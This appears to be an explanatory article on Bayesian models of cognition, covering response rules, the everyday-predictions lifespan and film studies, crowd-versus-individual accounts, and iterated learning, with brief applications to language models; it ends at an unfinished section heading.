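# Bayesian models of cognition as conditional distributions over responses, and their use in comparing minds with machines

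## What does it mean to model a mind as a conditional distribution over responses?

A Bayesian model of cognition is a mathematical account of how people draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, such as how a child works out the meaning of a new word after hearing it two or three times. The model assumes a person starts with a set of hypotheses, some more plausible than others, and uses the rules of probability to update how plausible each one is given the evidence. Researchers can then calculate how often people will give each possible answer to a question. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, has built such models with many colleagues since the early 2000s. He and his group now use the same methods to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

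### An example: sorting objects into two categories

People who see the same evidence and face the same question do not all give the same answer, so the model has to predict the proportion of each answer. In a task that the psychologists Medin and Schaffer devised in 1978 and Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley repeated in 1994, participants learned to sort objects into categories A and B. Each object had four features with two possible values each, so a string such as 0110 describes it completely. After studying five labelled members of A and four of B, participants classified those nine objects and seven new ones. They put the new object 0110 in category A 56 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for 0000 and 20 per cent for 1011.

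*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models a learner in this task, and the model gave 57, 95 and 13 per cent. Over all sixteen objects, the model's figures and people's answers had an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), with one adjustable parameter. But R² can be high even when a model exaggerates evenly, and this model's figures are too extreme at both ends of the scale. Goodman and colleagues assume that participants occasionally give an answer they think is wrong, through boredom or a slip of the hand, which would pull all the proportions toward one half.

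### Bayes' rule

The expression p(a | b) stands for the probability of a given that b holds. The probability of both together, p(a, b), equals p(a | b) p(b), and it also equals p(b | a) p(a). Setting the two products equal and dividing by p(b) yields Bayes' rule. As Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum explain in their handbook chapter *Bayesian models of cognition*, this is routine algebra until someone decides what the letters mean. Psychology comes in when a becomes a hypothesis h, b becomes the stimulus s (whatever the person sees or hears, including the question), and the probabilities measure degrees of belief:

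p(h | s) = p(s | h) p(h) / Σ p(s | h′) p(h′)

Here p(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(s | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Dividing their product by the sum of the same product over every hypothesis h′ under consideration gives the posterior p(h | s), the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose a friend is coughing. Lung cancer makes coughing likely but is rare, and stomach flu is common but seldom causes coughing. A cold is common and makes coughing likely, so it has the highest posterior.

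In the sorting task the hypotheses are rules, such as "an object belongs to A if its first feature is 0". Goodman and colleagues gave shorter rules a higher prior. Each example that a rule misclassifies divides its likelihood by about 2.7, at the setting that best fitted the data. The rule about the first feature gets two of the nine studied objects wrong, and so does the matching rule about the third. The rule about the fourth feature gets three wrong, and the rule about the second gets four. These rules are equally short and so have the same prior, and their posteriors, in that order, are 0.234, 0.234, 0.086 and 0.031. A longer rule that uses all four features classifies all nine objects correctly, which makes its likelihood about seven times that of the best short rules, but its prior is tens of thousands of times smaller than theirs.

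### The learner's posterior and the researcher's prediction

No experiment records a posterior over rules. It belongs to the learner that the researcher has imagined, while the data consist of responses: so many participants said A, so many said B. To predict those the researcher needs another distribution,

p(r | s, M) = Σ p(r | h) p(h | s, M)

where r is the response, M is the cognitive model (the researcher's whole package of hypotheses, prior, likelihood and response rule) and the sum runs over the hypotheses. For each hypothesis, take the probability that someone who held it would give response r to the question asked, weight it by the posterior, and add up.

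Each rule either puts an object in A or excludes it, but combining rules can produce an intermediate proportion of A responses, as it does for the object 0110. The rules about the first and fourth features put 0110 in A and have a combined posterior probability of 0.320. The rules about the second and third features exclude it and have a combined probability of 0.265. On these four rules alone, 55 per cent of responses should be A, and the full model, which includes many longer rules, gives 57 per cent. The proportion for 0000 is 95 per cent because all four short rules put it in A.

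Goodman and colleagues, including Griffiths, write this sum in nearly the same way, as the probability that a test object carries the label given the labelled examples, but without the symbol M. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) use the same form in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, under its statistical name, the posterior predictive distribution. *Knowing what to know* (2023), a paper on the design of experiments, makes the dependence on a model explicit and defines a cognitive model as something that associates each stimulus with a probability distribution over possible responses. The M is worth writing because the researcher assumes everything on the right-hand side. A different prior changes the prediction even when the participants and the stimulus are the same.

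The figure of 57 per cent need not be any participant's confidence. Each participant might hold the whole posterior and answer A with matching probability, or might have settled on a single rule, drawn from the posterior, and apply it without hesitation. Either way, the proportions in a large group would be the same. Goodman and colleagues favour the single rule, partly because individuals answer more consistently than the group average would suggest. If everyone instead weighed all the rules and gave the more probable answer, every participant would put 0110 in A, and the sum above would no longer hold. The formula therefore includes a response rule, an assumption about how beliefs become answers, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

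The formula does not guarantee a good fit either. Lake and colleagues tested a well-known Bayesian model of the "number game", in which people see a few numbers produced by a hidden computer program and judge whether it would also produce others. Given 8, 80 and 48, the model assigns a posterior probability of 0.89 to "multiples of 8". People also favored even numbers generally, numbers ending in 8, and numbers in the eighties. Across 5,100 combinations of examples and question, the correlation between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes was 0.66 (an R² of about 0.44). A neural network trained first to imitate the Bayesian model and then on people's answers reached 0.81, so the answers contained regularities that the Bayesian model had missed.

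### Rational analysis and Marr's levels

Why would anyone expect people's answers to resemble the output of Bayes' rule at all? The usual justification is rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John Anderson set out around 1990. It has six steps:

1. State precisely what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
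4. Derive the best behaviour under those conditions.
5. Compare that behaviour with the data.
6. If the prediction fails, revise and go round again.

Anderson wrote in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) that the predictions of a rational analysis come from the statistics of the environment, not from assumptions about how the mind is built. The fourth step of the analysis is to derive the optimal behavior, and when the evidence doesn't settle which conclusion is right, this step leads to Bayes' rule.

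In practice, the second step is often looser than Anderson describes. Goodman and colleagues took their hypotheses and prior from a grammar of logical rules, which they attribute to the learner, rather than from measurements of which categories the world contains. "Rational" then means rational given those assumptions, and a good fit partly reflects a good guess about the learner's hypotheses and prior.

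Rational analysis explains little about what happens inside the head. The standard vocabulary for this limit comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, with Griffiths as senior author) illustrates them with the flight of birds. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what a good solution looks like, which for birds is a matter of aerodynamics. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as the different patterns in which species flap and soar. The implementation level describes how muscles, bones and feathers physically carry out that procedure.

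Bayesian models of cognition normally sit at the computational level. Researchers use them to claim that people's answers approximate the solution to a certain inference problem, and many procedures could produce those answers. (Two from the sorting task were using the whole posterior and using a single rule.) Lake and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 artificial rounds of the number game, generated from the Bayesian model, before showing it any human data. On sets of numbers it had not seen, its answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. It would be hard to tell the two apart from their answers alone, even though the Bayesian model sums over 5,084 hypotheses and the network does not.

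The claim that people behave roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes does not imply that their brains calculate with it. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum concede that a model at this level is unlikely to predict that a response takes 450 milliseconds, or that it takes longer when the stimulus moves to another part of the visual field. But the model does constrain proposed mechanisms, which have to produce the behaviour it describes.

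### A short history

Psychologists began comparing people with Bayes' rule in the 1950s and 1960s. In a typical experiment, the participant saw a marble, knew that it came from one of two urns with different mixtures of colours, and reported the probability that it came from the first. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by too little, so researchers called them "conservative". In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that participants tended to judge by the evidence in front of them and neglect the base rates (the prior). Kahneman and Tversky thought the results discouraging for anyone who regarded people as intuitive statisticians.

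In both lines of work, participants stated a probability, in effect reporting their own posterior. In the revival that began in the late 1980s, they mostly gave other kinds of response. Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule in 1987 to derive how far an animal or a person should generalise from one object to another. Anderson's 1990 book extended the approach to memory, categorisation and causal learning, and in 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that a well-known error in logical reasoning makes sense as an efficient search for information. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* then proposed that two apparently different ways of generalising, abstracting a rule and judging similarity to known examples, are special cases of one Bayesian calculation. Griffiths worked with him on much of the research that followed, and in 2024 Griffiths, Chater and Tenenbaum edited a textbook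 for the field, also titled *Bayesian Models of Cognition*.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes the text so far and outputs a probability, p(next token | text so far), for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a two-token answer t₁t₂ to a prompt s is therefore p(t₁ | s) p(t₂ | s, t₁), and a longer answer adds one factor for each further token.

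A language model's probabilities for the next word also form a conditional distribution over responses. A researcher with enough access to the model can read them directly, whereas with people one has to count answers. But this distribution corresponds to p(r | s), which is over responses, and not to p(h | s), which is over hypotheses. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 after the words "Tomorrow there will be", that doesn't establish whether anything in the network amounts to a 70 per cent belief that it will rain, and nobody wrote hypotheses or a prior into the system that would settle the question.

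Rational analysis has an unusual advantage when applied to a neural network, because people chose the problem that the network learned to solve. Ku and colleagues reason that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, matched this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, which appears less often in writing.

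The network consists of simple units joined by billions of weighted connections. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they differ from one prompt to the next. Activations belong roughly to Marr's implementation level, although Ku and colleagues observe that the boundary between this level and the algorithmic level is less clear in neural networks. Researchers can overwrite activations while the network runs and see whether the answer changes, much as neuroscientists use light to switch on chosen neurons.

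Two comparisons between minds and machines build on these facts. In one, researchers treat the language model as another participant. They give it the same stimuli that people get, fit the same cognitive models to its responses, and ask which prior would account for them. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) is an example. One of the models it fits, which researchers also use for human perception, treats each estimate as a weighted average of the current stimulus and a fixed prior belief. The paper does not treat a good fit of this kind as sufficient evidence that a language model behaves in a Bayesian way.

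The other comparison is between conditioning and injection, in which researchers add a direction associated with some concept to a language model's activations. In a Bayesian model, the predicted responses shift when the stimulus changes, because the posterior changes with it, or when the researcher writes a different prior into M. Injection can shift the responses without changing the text. Researchers can use Bayes' rule to test whether the responses shift as they would have with new evidence or a new prior.

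## How does a Bayesian model turn a stimulus into predicted responses?

A Bayesian model first uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior from the stimulus, then applies a response rule to turn that posterior into predicted responses. The response rule usually gets less attention, but it can change the prediction a great deal.

Suppose you meet a 50-year-old man and have to guess the age at which he will die. To keep the arithmetic short, you consider only three ages, 60, 80 and 100, and give them prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

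The stimulus is his age, so the likelihood is the probability of meeting him at 50 if he has a certain lifespan. If you are equally likely to meet a man in any year of his life, this probability is 1/60 for a man who lives to 60, 1/80 for one who lives to 80 and 1/100 for one who lives to 100. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, divide by the sum of the three products (0.01292), and you have the posterior:

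| Lifespan | Prior | Likelihood at age 50 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 1/60 | 0.00417 | 0.32 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 1/80 | 0.00625 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1/100 | 0.00250 | 0.19 |

(The posteriors add up to 0.99 because of rounding.) A lifespan of 80 is still the most probable, but 60 is now more probable than 100, because any single year makes up a larger share of a shorter life.

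If the man is 70, he can't have a lifespan of 60, so that hypothesis has a likelihood of 0 and the posterior becomes 0, 0.71 and 0.29. The other two likelihoods are still 1/80 and 1/100, so a lifespan of 80 is two and a half times as probable as 100 at either age. In this model, a man's age matters only because it rules out some lifespans, so the prediction for a man of 20 is the same as for a man of 50.

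### Four response rules

One response rule is to choose the most probable hypothesis. Everyone with the posterior for age 50 then answers 80, so the model predicts no variation between people.

Another rule is to sample, which means picking a hypothesis at random with a probability equal to its posterior. If the posterior is 32 per cent for 60, 48 per cent for 80 and 19 per cent for 100, the predicted answers have those same proportions.

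A third rule falls between these two. It squares each posterior probability and divides the result by the sum of the squares. Squaring widens the gaps between the probabilities, so the answer is now 60 in 28 per cent of cases, 80 in 62 per cent and 100 in 10 per cent. Someone would produce these figures by drawing two samples, answering if they agree and starting again if they don't. The squaring rule is one case of Luce's choice rule, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, which raises each probability to some power. A power of 1 gives plain sampling, and as the power grows, the answers approach those of someone who always picks the most probable hypothesis.

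The last rule is to report the posterior median, the lifespan at which the running total of probability, starting from the shortest lifespan, reaches one half. The total is 0.32 at 60 and 0.81 at 80, so everyone answers 80.

| Response rule | Answers of 60 | Answers of 80 | Answers of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One sample | 32% | 48% | 19% |
| Squared posterior | 28% | 62% | 10% |
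| Posterior median | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The median and the most probable hypothesis coincide here, but they can differ. With priors of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, the posterior at age 50 is 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31, so the most probable lifespan is 60 while the median is still 80. Choosing the most probable hypothesis gives the best chance of being exactly right, while choosing the median minimizes the average size of the error. The median makes more sense for a quantity such as a lifespan, because missing by two years is better than missing by twenty.

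### Predicting lifespans, films and cakes

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked undergraduates to make guesses of this kind. Two groups, of 208 and 142 students, each answered questions about five quantities. The questions included the total takings of a film that had made $10 million so far and the length of a poem from which a friend had quoted line 5. The other quantities were lifespans, the reigns of pharaohs, marriages, the running times of films, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, and time on hold to a box office. Every question came in five versions (ages 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 for lifespans), and each student saw only one version of a given question.

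For every quantity, the model used a likelihood of 1 divided by the total and gave the posterior median as its response. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took most of the priors from public records, such as a life table and the box-office takings of 5,302 films. The shape of the prior then determines how the prediction should change with the number in the question.

Lifespans roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best prediction of lifespan for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is about 75 years. For a man of 75 it is several years more, and for a man of 96 it is barely more than his current age.

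Film takings follow a power law. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, and the probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), where γ is a positive number that sets how rare large totals are. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood 1/T implies that, if a film has taken t so far, the probability that its total will exceed a larger value x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median, x = 2^(1/γ) × t, so the prediction is always the same multiple of the current figure. For films the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has made $40 million is predicted to make about $60 million in total, and one that has made $6 million about $9 million. The same rule would give absurd predictions for human lifespans, such as 15 years for a girl of 10 and 112 for a man of 75.

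The reigns of pharaohs and the terms of representatives follow a third kind of distribution, the Erlang, which rises to a peak and then falls away exponentially. The best prediction is the median, t + β ln 2, where β is the distribution's scale, so the model adds a constant to the time elapsed so far, t. With the true value of β for pharaohs, 9.34, it adds about six and a half years, whether the pharaoh has ruled for one year or for 23.

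Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the students' median answers from the model's predictions for lifespans, film takings, running times, poem lengths and terms in the House, even though they had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. The students evidently did not use one rule for everything, such as the all-purpose prior that the astrophysicist Richard Gott had proposed for problems of this type. Gott's prior is proportional to 1/T, a power law with γ = 1, so the predicted total is always double the number in the question. For example, it predicts that a man of 96 will live to 192.

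Predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median reply was 30 years, which corresponds to a β of 17.9. With that prior, the model adds about twelve years to the time already reigned and comes close to the students' predictions. So the students seem to have known what kind of distribution to expect but not its average. Baking times have an irregular distribution that matches no standard curve, but the students' answers were still close to the model's. For time on hold, experts disagree about the true distribution, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards to find the prior that best accounted for the answers. This method can reveal what people assume, but it doesn't test whether they are right. Researchers have since used it with GPT-4. Griffiths and Tenenbaum left marriages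 out of the analysis because 52 per cent of students predicted that the marriage would last forever.

### Do single answers behave like samples?

Suppose forty people with the same posterior are asked about the 50-year-old. If each reports the posterior median, all forty say 80, but if each draws one sample from the posterior, about 13 say 60, 19 say 80 and 8 say 100. The median of the forty answers is 80 either way, so we can't tell from the medians in the 2006 study which rule the students followed.

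The spread of the answers is more informative. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, compared the whole distribution of answers in the 2006 data with the whole posterior. They checked, for instance, whether the value that exceeds a quarter of the students' answers also exceeds a quarter of the posterior. Pooled over seven quantities, the two distributions matched closely. If students had worked out the best answer and then made small random errors, their answers would have clustered around the median. The match was weaker for some quantities, including lifespans, where the students' answers were more tightly bunched than the posterior. A response rule with a power above 1 would produce this tighter bunching.

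If people sample, one person's answers to the same question should also vary. *Rational variability in children's causal inferences* (Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of this idea that Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published in 2008. Adults guessed facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then guessed again, some immediately and others two weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, especially when the guesses were two weeks apart. If the first guess had already used everything the person knew, the second would have added nothing. But averaging would also help a person who had one fixed best guess and added random error to it each time. The result therefore shows that answers vary within a person, but not that they vary in proportion to a posterior.

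Denison and colleagues tested the proportions directly with four- and five-year-olds. In their first experiment, forty children saw a bag with four red blocks for every blue one. A block fell out of the bag unseen, and the children guessed its colour. Each child did this three times, either in one session or a week apart. Across children, the guesses were consistent with the proportions in the bag. As with the adults, a child's guesses depended less on one another when they were made a week apart.

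A child who always tries to name the most likely colour, but makes a mistake a fifth of the time, would also say "red" in 80 per cent of cases. The next two experiments therefore varied the proportions of the colours. The children's guesses changed with the proportions, which a constant rate of mistakes can't explain. In the fourth experiment, the block was selected in two steps, so that the probability of a colour differed from its overall frequency. The guesses matched the probability, so the children were doing more than counting blocks.

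### Why would anyone answer from a single sample?

Vul and colleagues argue that sampling can be a good policy because thinking takes time, even though it makes answers less accurate. If the posterior for the 50-year-old is correct, someone who always answers 80 will be right 48 per cent of the time, while someone who answers with one sample will be right 38 per cent of the time. But exact Bayesian inference has to consider every hypothesis, and six variables alone can stand in more than three million different causal structures. Computer scientists face the same problem and often solve it by sampling, though they normally use hundreds or thousands of samples.

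A decision needs far fewer samples. For the man aged 70, only two lifespans are left, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. If you draw an odd number of samples and give the answer that appears most often, the formula in *One and Done?* shows that you will be right 59 per cent of the time with one sample and 63 per cent with three, compared with 50 per cent for a blind guess and 71 per cent for using the full posterior. If giving an answer takes ten times as long as drawing a sample, and mistakes carry no penalty, one sample per answer is the best choice. In the time it takes to make 100 blind guesses, you would get 50 right by guessing, 54 with one sample per answer, and 48 with three.

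The best number of samples depends on the difficulty of the question and the penalty for mistakes. Vul and colleagues averaged over all levels of difficulty and found that, when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes carry no penalty, even one sample isn't worth drawing unless acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. They consider a ratio near ten realistic for most experiments, but admit this is speculation because nobody has measured how long a sample takes.

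Their account predicts that people draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly chose between two options that paid off with different probabilities. They used the choices in each study to estimate the power in Luce's rule, and used that power to estimate the number of samples per decision. The estimated number of samples tended to be larger when participants could gain more money by always choosing the better option, with a correlation of 0.61 between the logarithms of the two quantities. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this is supporting evidence but not a controlled test.

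Vul and colleagues don't claim that people always answer from a few samples. People seem to use many samples or the whole posterior when they give graded judgements, such as how similar two things are or how likely one event is to cause another. Simple movements and perceptual judgements also often come much closer to the Bayesian optimum.

### Can a group match a posterior that none of its members hold?

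In 1906 Francis Galton collected guesses that visitors to a livestock show had made of an ox's weight. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. An average of many guesses can be this accurate even if no visitor knows much about oxen. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply that shares the 2006 paper's main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, suspected that the students' predictions were accurate for the same reason.

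Each simulated person knows very little, recalling only two examples of the quantity in question, such as the lifespans of two people. The person discards any example smaller than the number in the question and reports the smallest one left. If none are left, the person answers with a number 30 per cent larger than the one in the question.

Suppose a crowd of such people guess the lifespan of the 50-year-old. Each person recalls two lifespans drawn at random from the prior and reports the smaller. They answer 60 if at least one of the two is 60, which happens 44 per cent of the time, and 100 only if both are 100, which happens 6 per cent of the time. The other 50 per cent answer 80, so the median answer is 80, as in the Bayesian model. Nobody in this crowd has a prior over all three lifespans or multiplies it by a likelihood. The variety of lifespans that different people recall stands in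 for the prior, and reporting the smaller number works rather like the likelihood, because it also favours short lifespans.

Mozer and colleagues' simulation came closer than the Bayesian model to the students' medians on six of the eight quantities from the 2006 study. It did worse on pharaohs and much worse on lifespans, where it often predicted that a man of 96 would live to almost 125. Lowering the last-resort guess from 30 per cent to 3 per cent fixed this, but it gave the simulated people some extra knowledge about how long humans live. The students' medians varied at least as much as the simulated ones, so Mozer and colleagues could not reject their model for being too erratic.

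Their result shows that a fit to group medians is weak evidence about what any individual knows, but it doesn't show that individuals know only two examples. In *The wisdom of individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) later asked people a chain of questions in which each answer determined the next question. The results did not fit the model with a few remembered examples, and suggested that individuals have fairly sophisticated knowledge.

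The full distribution of answers can also distinguish between accounts that predict the same median. In the lifespan example, the crowd whose members each have two memories gives answers of 60, 80 and 100 in proportions of 44, 50 and 6 per cent, while a crowd that samples from the posterior gives them in proportions of 32, 48 and 19 per cent. But even a perfect match to the posterior would not show whether each person is uncertain or sure of a single lifespan, just as the group's proportions could not show this in the sorting task.

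To tell these crowds apart, researchers have to question the same person more than once. Vul and colleagues asked people for several estimates of the price of a product, such as a diamond ring. The differences between people roughly followed the spread of real prices, but each person's own estimates varied much less. Perhaps each person knew only a narrow range of prices, or perhaps people knew the full range but kept reusing the first few samples that came to mind. Vul and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because a person's guesses become less alike over time, and partly because people with poorer working memory give second guesses that are less like their first. A false belief about prices should not fade in two weeks or depend on working memory.

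### One model for the belief, another for the response

The same posterior can lead to different answers, so it helps to model the belief and the response separately. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) turn this into a general method in *Observing the Observer (I)*. Their perceptual model describes the subject's inference. It contains the subject's prior and likelihood and yields a posterior for any series of stimuli. Their response model converts that posterior into a prediction of what the experimenter will observe, which may be a choice, a reaction time or a measurement of brain activity.

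To predict choices, the model uses a loss function, which states how bad each action would be in each possible situation. The subject picks the action with the lowest expected loss, perhaps with some random noise. Several of the rules for the lifespan example follow from particular loss functions. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the best choice is the most probable hypothesis. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error, the best choice is the median. If you were planning the man's pension, and each year of underestimating his lifespan cost five times as much as a year of overestimating it, your best answer when he is 50 would be 100, even though you think it is the least probable of the three.

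The subject infers something about the world from the stimuli, and the experimenter models that inference to infer the subject's prior and loss from the responses. The experimenter picks a candidate prior and loss, works out what the subject would believe after each stimulus, and calculates how probable the actual responses would be. Repeating this with other candidates shows which ones best account for the responses.

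Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (II)*, applied the method to the reaction times of 19 people. On each trial a participant heard one of two tones, then saw a face or a house and pressed a button as quickly as possible to say which it was. How well the tone predicted the picture changed every 28 to 40 trials. Participants responded faster when the tone was a better predictor, so their reaction times carried information about what they expected to see.

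There were two candidate perceptual models for these times. In one, the participant believes that the link between tone and picture never changes, so each new trial has less influence than the one before. In the other, the participant believes that the link drifts, and gradually discounts old trials. Both used the same loss function, which balanced the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for a delay, and this allows the method to predict reaction times.

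Daunizeau and colleagues first tested the method on simulated reaction times. It nearly always identified the model that had generated the data, even when there was as much noise as signal. It could not recover the prior of the simulated learner who believed in a fixed link, because that prior affected only the first few trials. With the real participants, the evidence clearly favoured one model for 13 of the 19, and for 12 of those 13 it was the model with a changing link. This was expected, because the experimenters had chosen an easy case to check that the method works and had told participants that the link would change. Unlike the medians of the 2006 study, though, these fits are for individual people, each of whom responded to hundreds of stimuli.

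Later studies have used this separation to test ideas about either part. *Modeling the Evolution of Beliefs Using an Attentional Focus Mechanism* (2015) compares perceptual models with and without a role for attention, and pairs them with different response models, some of which attribute imperfect choices to randomness in how the brain represents the posterior. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), a Bayesian observer model computes what participants should believe about decks of cards after seeing some of the cards. This model doesn't predict which deck they will explore next, so the study adds three candidate strategies and compares them with the participants' choices.

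Daunizeau and colleagues point out that different combinations of prior and loss can produce exactly the same choices. The method therefore can't identify the right pair on its own, and the experimenter has to decide in advance which forms of each to consider.

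## How can a hidden prior be recovered from people's or a language model's answers?

Researchers can't observe a prior directly, so they infer it from the answers people or language models give to different stimuli. One method, direct fitting, takes a single set of answers and uses Bayes' rule to work out which prior would have produced them. Another, iterated learning, uses each answer to generate the next question until the answers have the same distribution as the prior. Both methods rely on assumptions about the likelihood and the response rule, and can produce the wrong prior if those assumptions are false.

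### Working backwards from the answers

In the earlier example, a 50-year-old man will live to 60, 80 or 100. Suppose 32, 48 and 19 per cent of a large group of people give these three answers, respectively. If each answer is one sample from the posterior, the posterior has the same proportions. Dividing each proportion by its likelihood (1/60, 1/80 or 1/100) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

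The inferred prior depends on the assumed response rule. A researcher who thought that people follow the squaring rule would infer a prior of 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33 from the same answers. If the researcher knew only that the median answer was 80, many priors would fit.

In practice, researchers ask about several ages and assume that the prior has a standard shape, such as a Gaussian or a power law. They then find the version that best predicts the answers, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did for time on hold. Ku and colleagues recount that in 2024 Griffiths and other colleagues used the same Bayesian model to recover GPT-4's priors for everyday quantities, which looked much like people's. But fitting a Gaussian can't reveal a prior with two peaks. *The wisdom of individuals* points out that answers to a handful of stimuli give only a few snapshots of the posterior, so a good fit leaves much of the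 prior untested.

### Iterated learning

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change. Children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves, and small changes can build up over the generations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if every learner in such a chain follows Bayes' rule:

1. A learner sees a stimulus and computes the posterior.
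2. The learner samples one hypothesis from the posterior.
3. That hypothesis generates a new stimulus, drawn from the likelihood.
4. The next learner sees the new stimulus, and the cycle repeats.

In the lifespan example, the learner sees a man's age and answers with a lifespan. A computer then picks an age at random between 0 and that lifespan, and the next learner has to predict the lifespan of a man of that age. If a large number of chains start from a lifespan of 100, the answers change as follows:

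| Round | Answers of 60 | Answers of 80 | Answers of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 43% | 37% |
| 2 | 24% | 49% | 27% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

By the third round, the proportions match the prior and then stay the same. Chains that start from 60 end up with the same proportions. The researcher can read the prior off the final answers without assuming a particular shape for it.

### Why the chain settles on the prior

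Suppose that in some round the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior, p(h). The probability that the next learner sees stimulus s is then p(s) = Σ p(s | h) p(h), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. To find the probability that this learner picks hypothesis h′, add up over all possible stimuli:

Σ p(h′ | s) p(s) = Σ [p(s | h′) p(h′) / p(s)] p(s) = p(h′) Σ p(s | h′) = p(h′)

The first step uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the posterior. Then p(s) cancels, and the last sum equals 1 because the learner must see some stimulus. So the next learner's hypotheses also follow the prior, and the distribution stays the same from then on. Statisticians call this the chain's stationary distribution. Griffiths and Kalish explain intuitively that chains move toward it because the prior affects every round, while the first stimulus affects the chain only once.

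The proof assumes that all learners share one prior, which holds automatically if one person with a stable prior answers every question. It also assumes that each learner samples from the posterior, and that new stimuli come from the likelihood the learners assume. Finally, the starting point stops mattering only if the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other.

A wrong likelihood can distort the result without any visible sign. Suppose people treat an age of 50 as equally likely for all three lifespans, but the computer still picks ages as before. The chain then settles on 19, 50 and 31 per cent, and the researcher overestimates the lifespans people expect.

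### What if learners choose the best hypothesis?

Suppose everyone in the lifespan chain gives the most probable answer, which is 80 for any man under 80 and 100 for anyone older. Once somebody has said 80, the next man is under 80, so every later answer is also 80. The researcher would conclude that people are certain that men live to 80. Priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25 both lead to this result, so the researcher can't use the chain to tell them apart.

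Griffiths and Kalish give a formula for a case with two languages, where each learner hears one piece of evidence about which language the previous person speaks. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and learners give the first language a prior probability of 0.6. If learners sample a language from their posterior distribution, 60 per cent of them end up speaking the first language. If they choose the more probable language, 95 per cent do, and this would be the same if the prior were 0.9.

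*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, shows how much a chain of learners can exaggerate the prior. In its model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, and learners slightly prefer regular languages. The four languages that put every meaning in the same class have a combined prior probability of about 2 per cent. When each learner chooses the best hypothesis, these languages make up 58 per cent of the long-run distribution if learners see ten examples, and 84 per cent if they see only three. Such chains still favour hypotheses with a high prior, but the final proportions can differ greatly from the prior.

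### Chains of people

Psychologists first tried iterated learning on problems where they already knew what people tend to expect. *The wisdom of individuals* describes one experiment in which each person learned how one quantity depends on another, such as stopping distance on speed, and that person's answers became the examples for the next. Some of these chains of learners started with a falling line, others with a curve or random pairs of numbers. After eight people, every chain had arrived at a rising straight line, the relationship people find easiest to learn.

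Another experiment ran each chain with a single participant. Participants saw some members of a category and picked the most likely structure for the whole category. The computer then used their choice to generate the next set of examples. The structures that earlier studies had found easiest to learn soon dominated participants' choices.

*The wisdom of individuals* ran each chain within one person, using the everyday quantities from the 2006 study. These chains are a good test of the rival idea that each person remembers only two examples. Someone who remembers lifespans of 70 and 89 answers 70 whenever the man in the question is under 70. The next man is then also under 70, so the chain gets stuck at 70. A person who samples from a full posterior would keep giving different answers. Repeating the questions therefore distinguishes the two accounts far better than a single round does, and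 it allowed the study to reject the two-example account.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People

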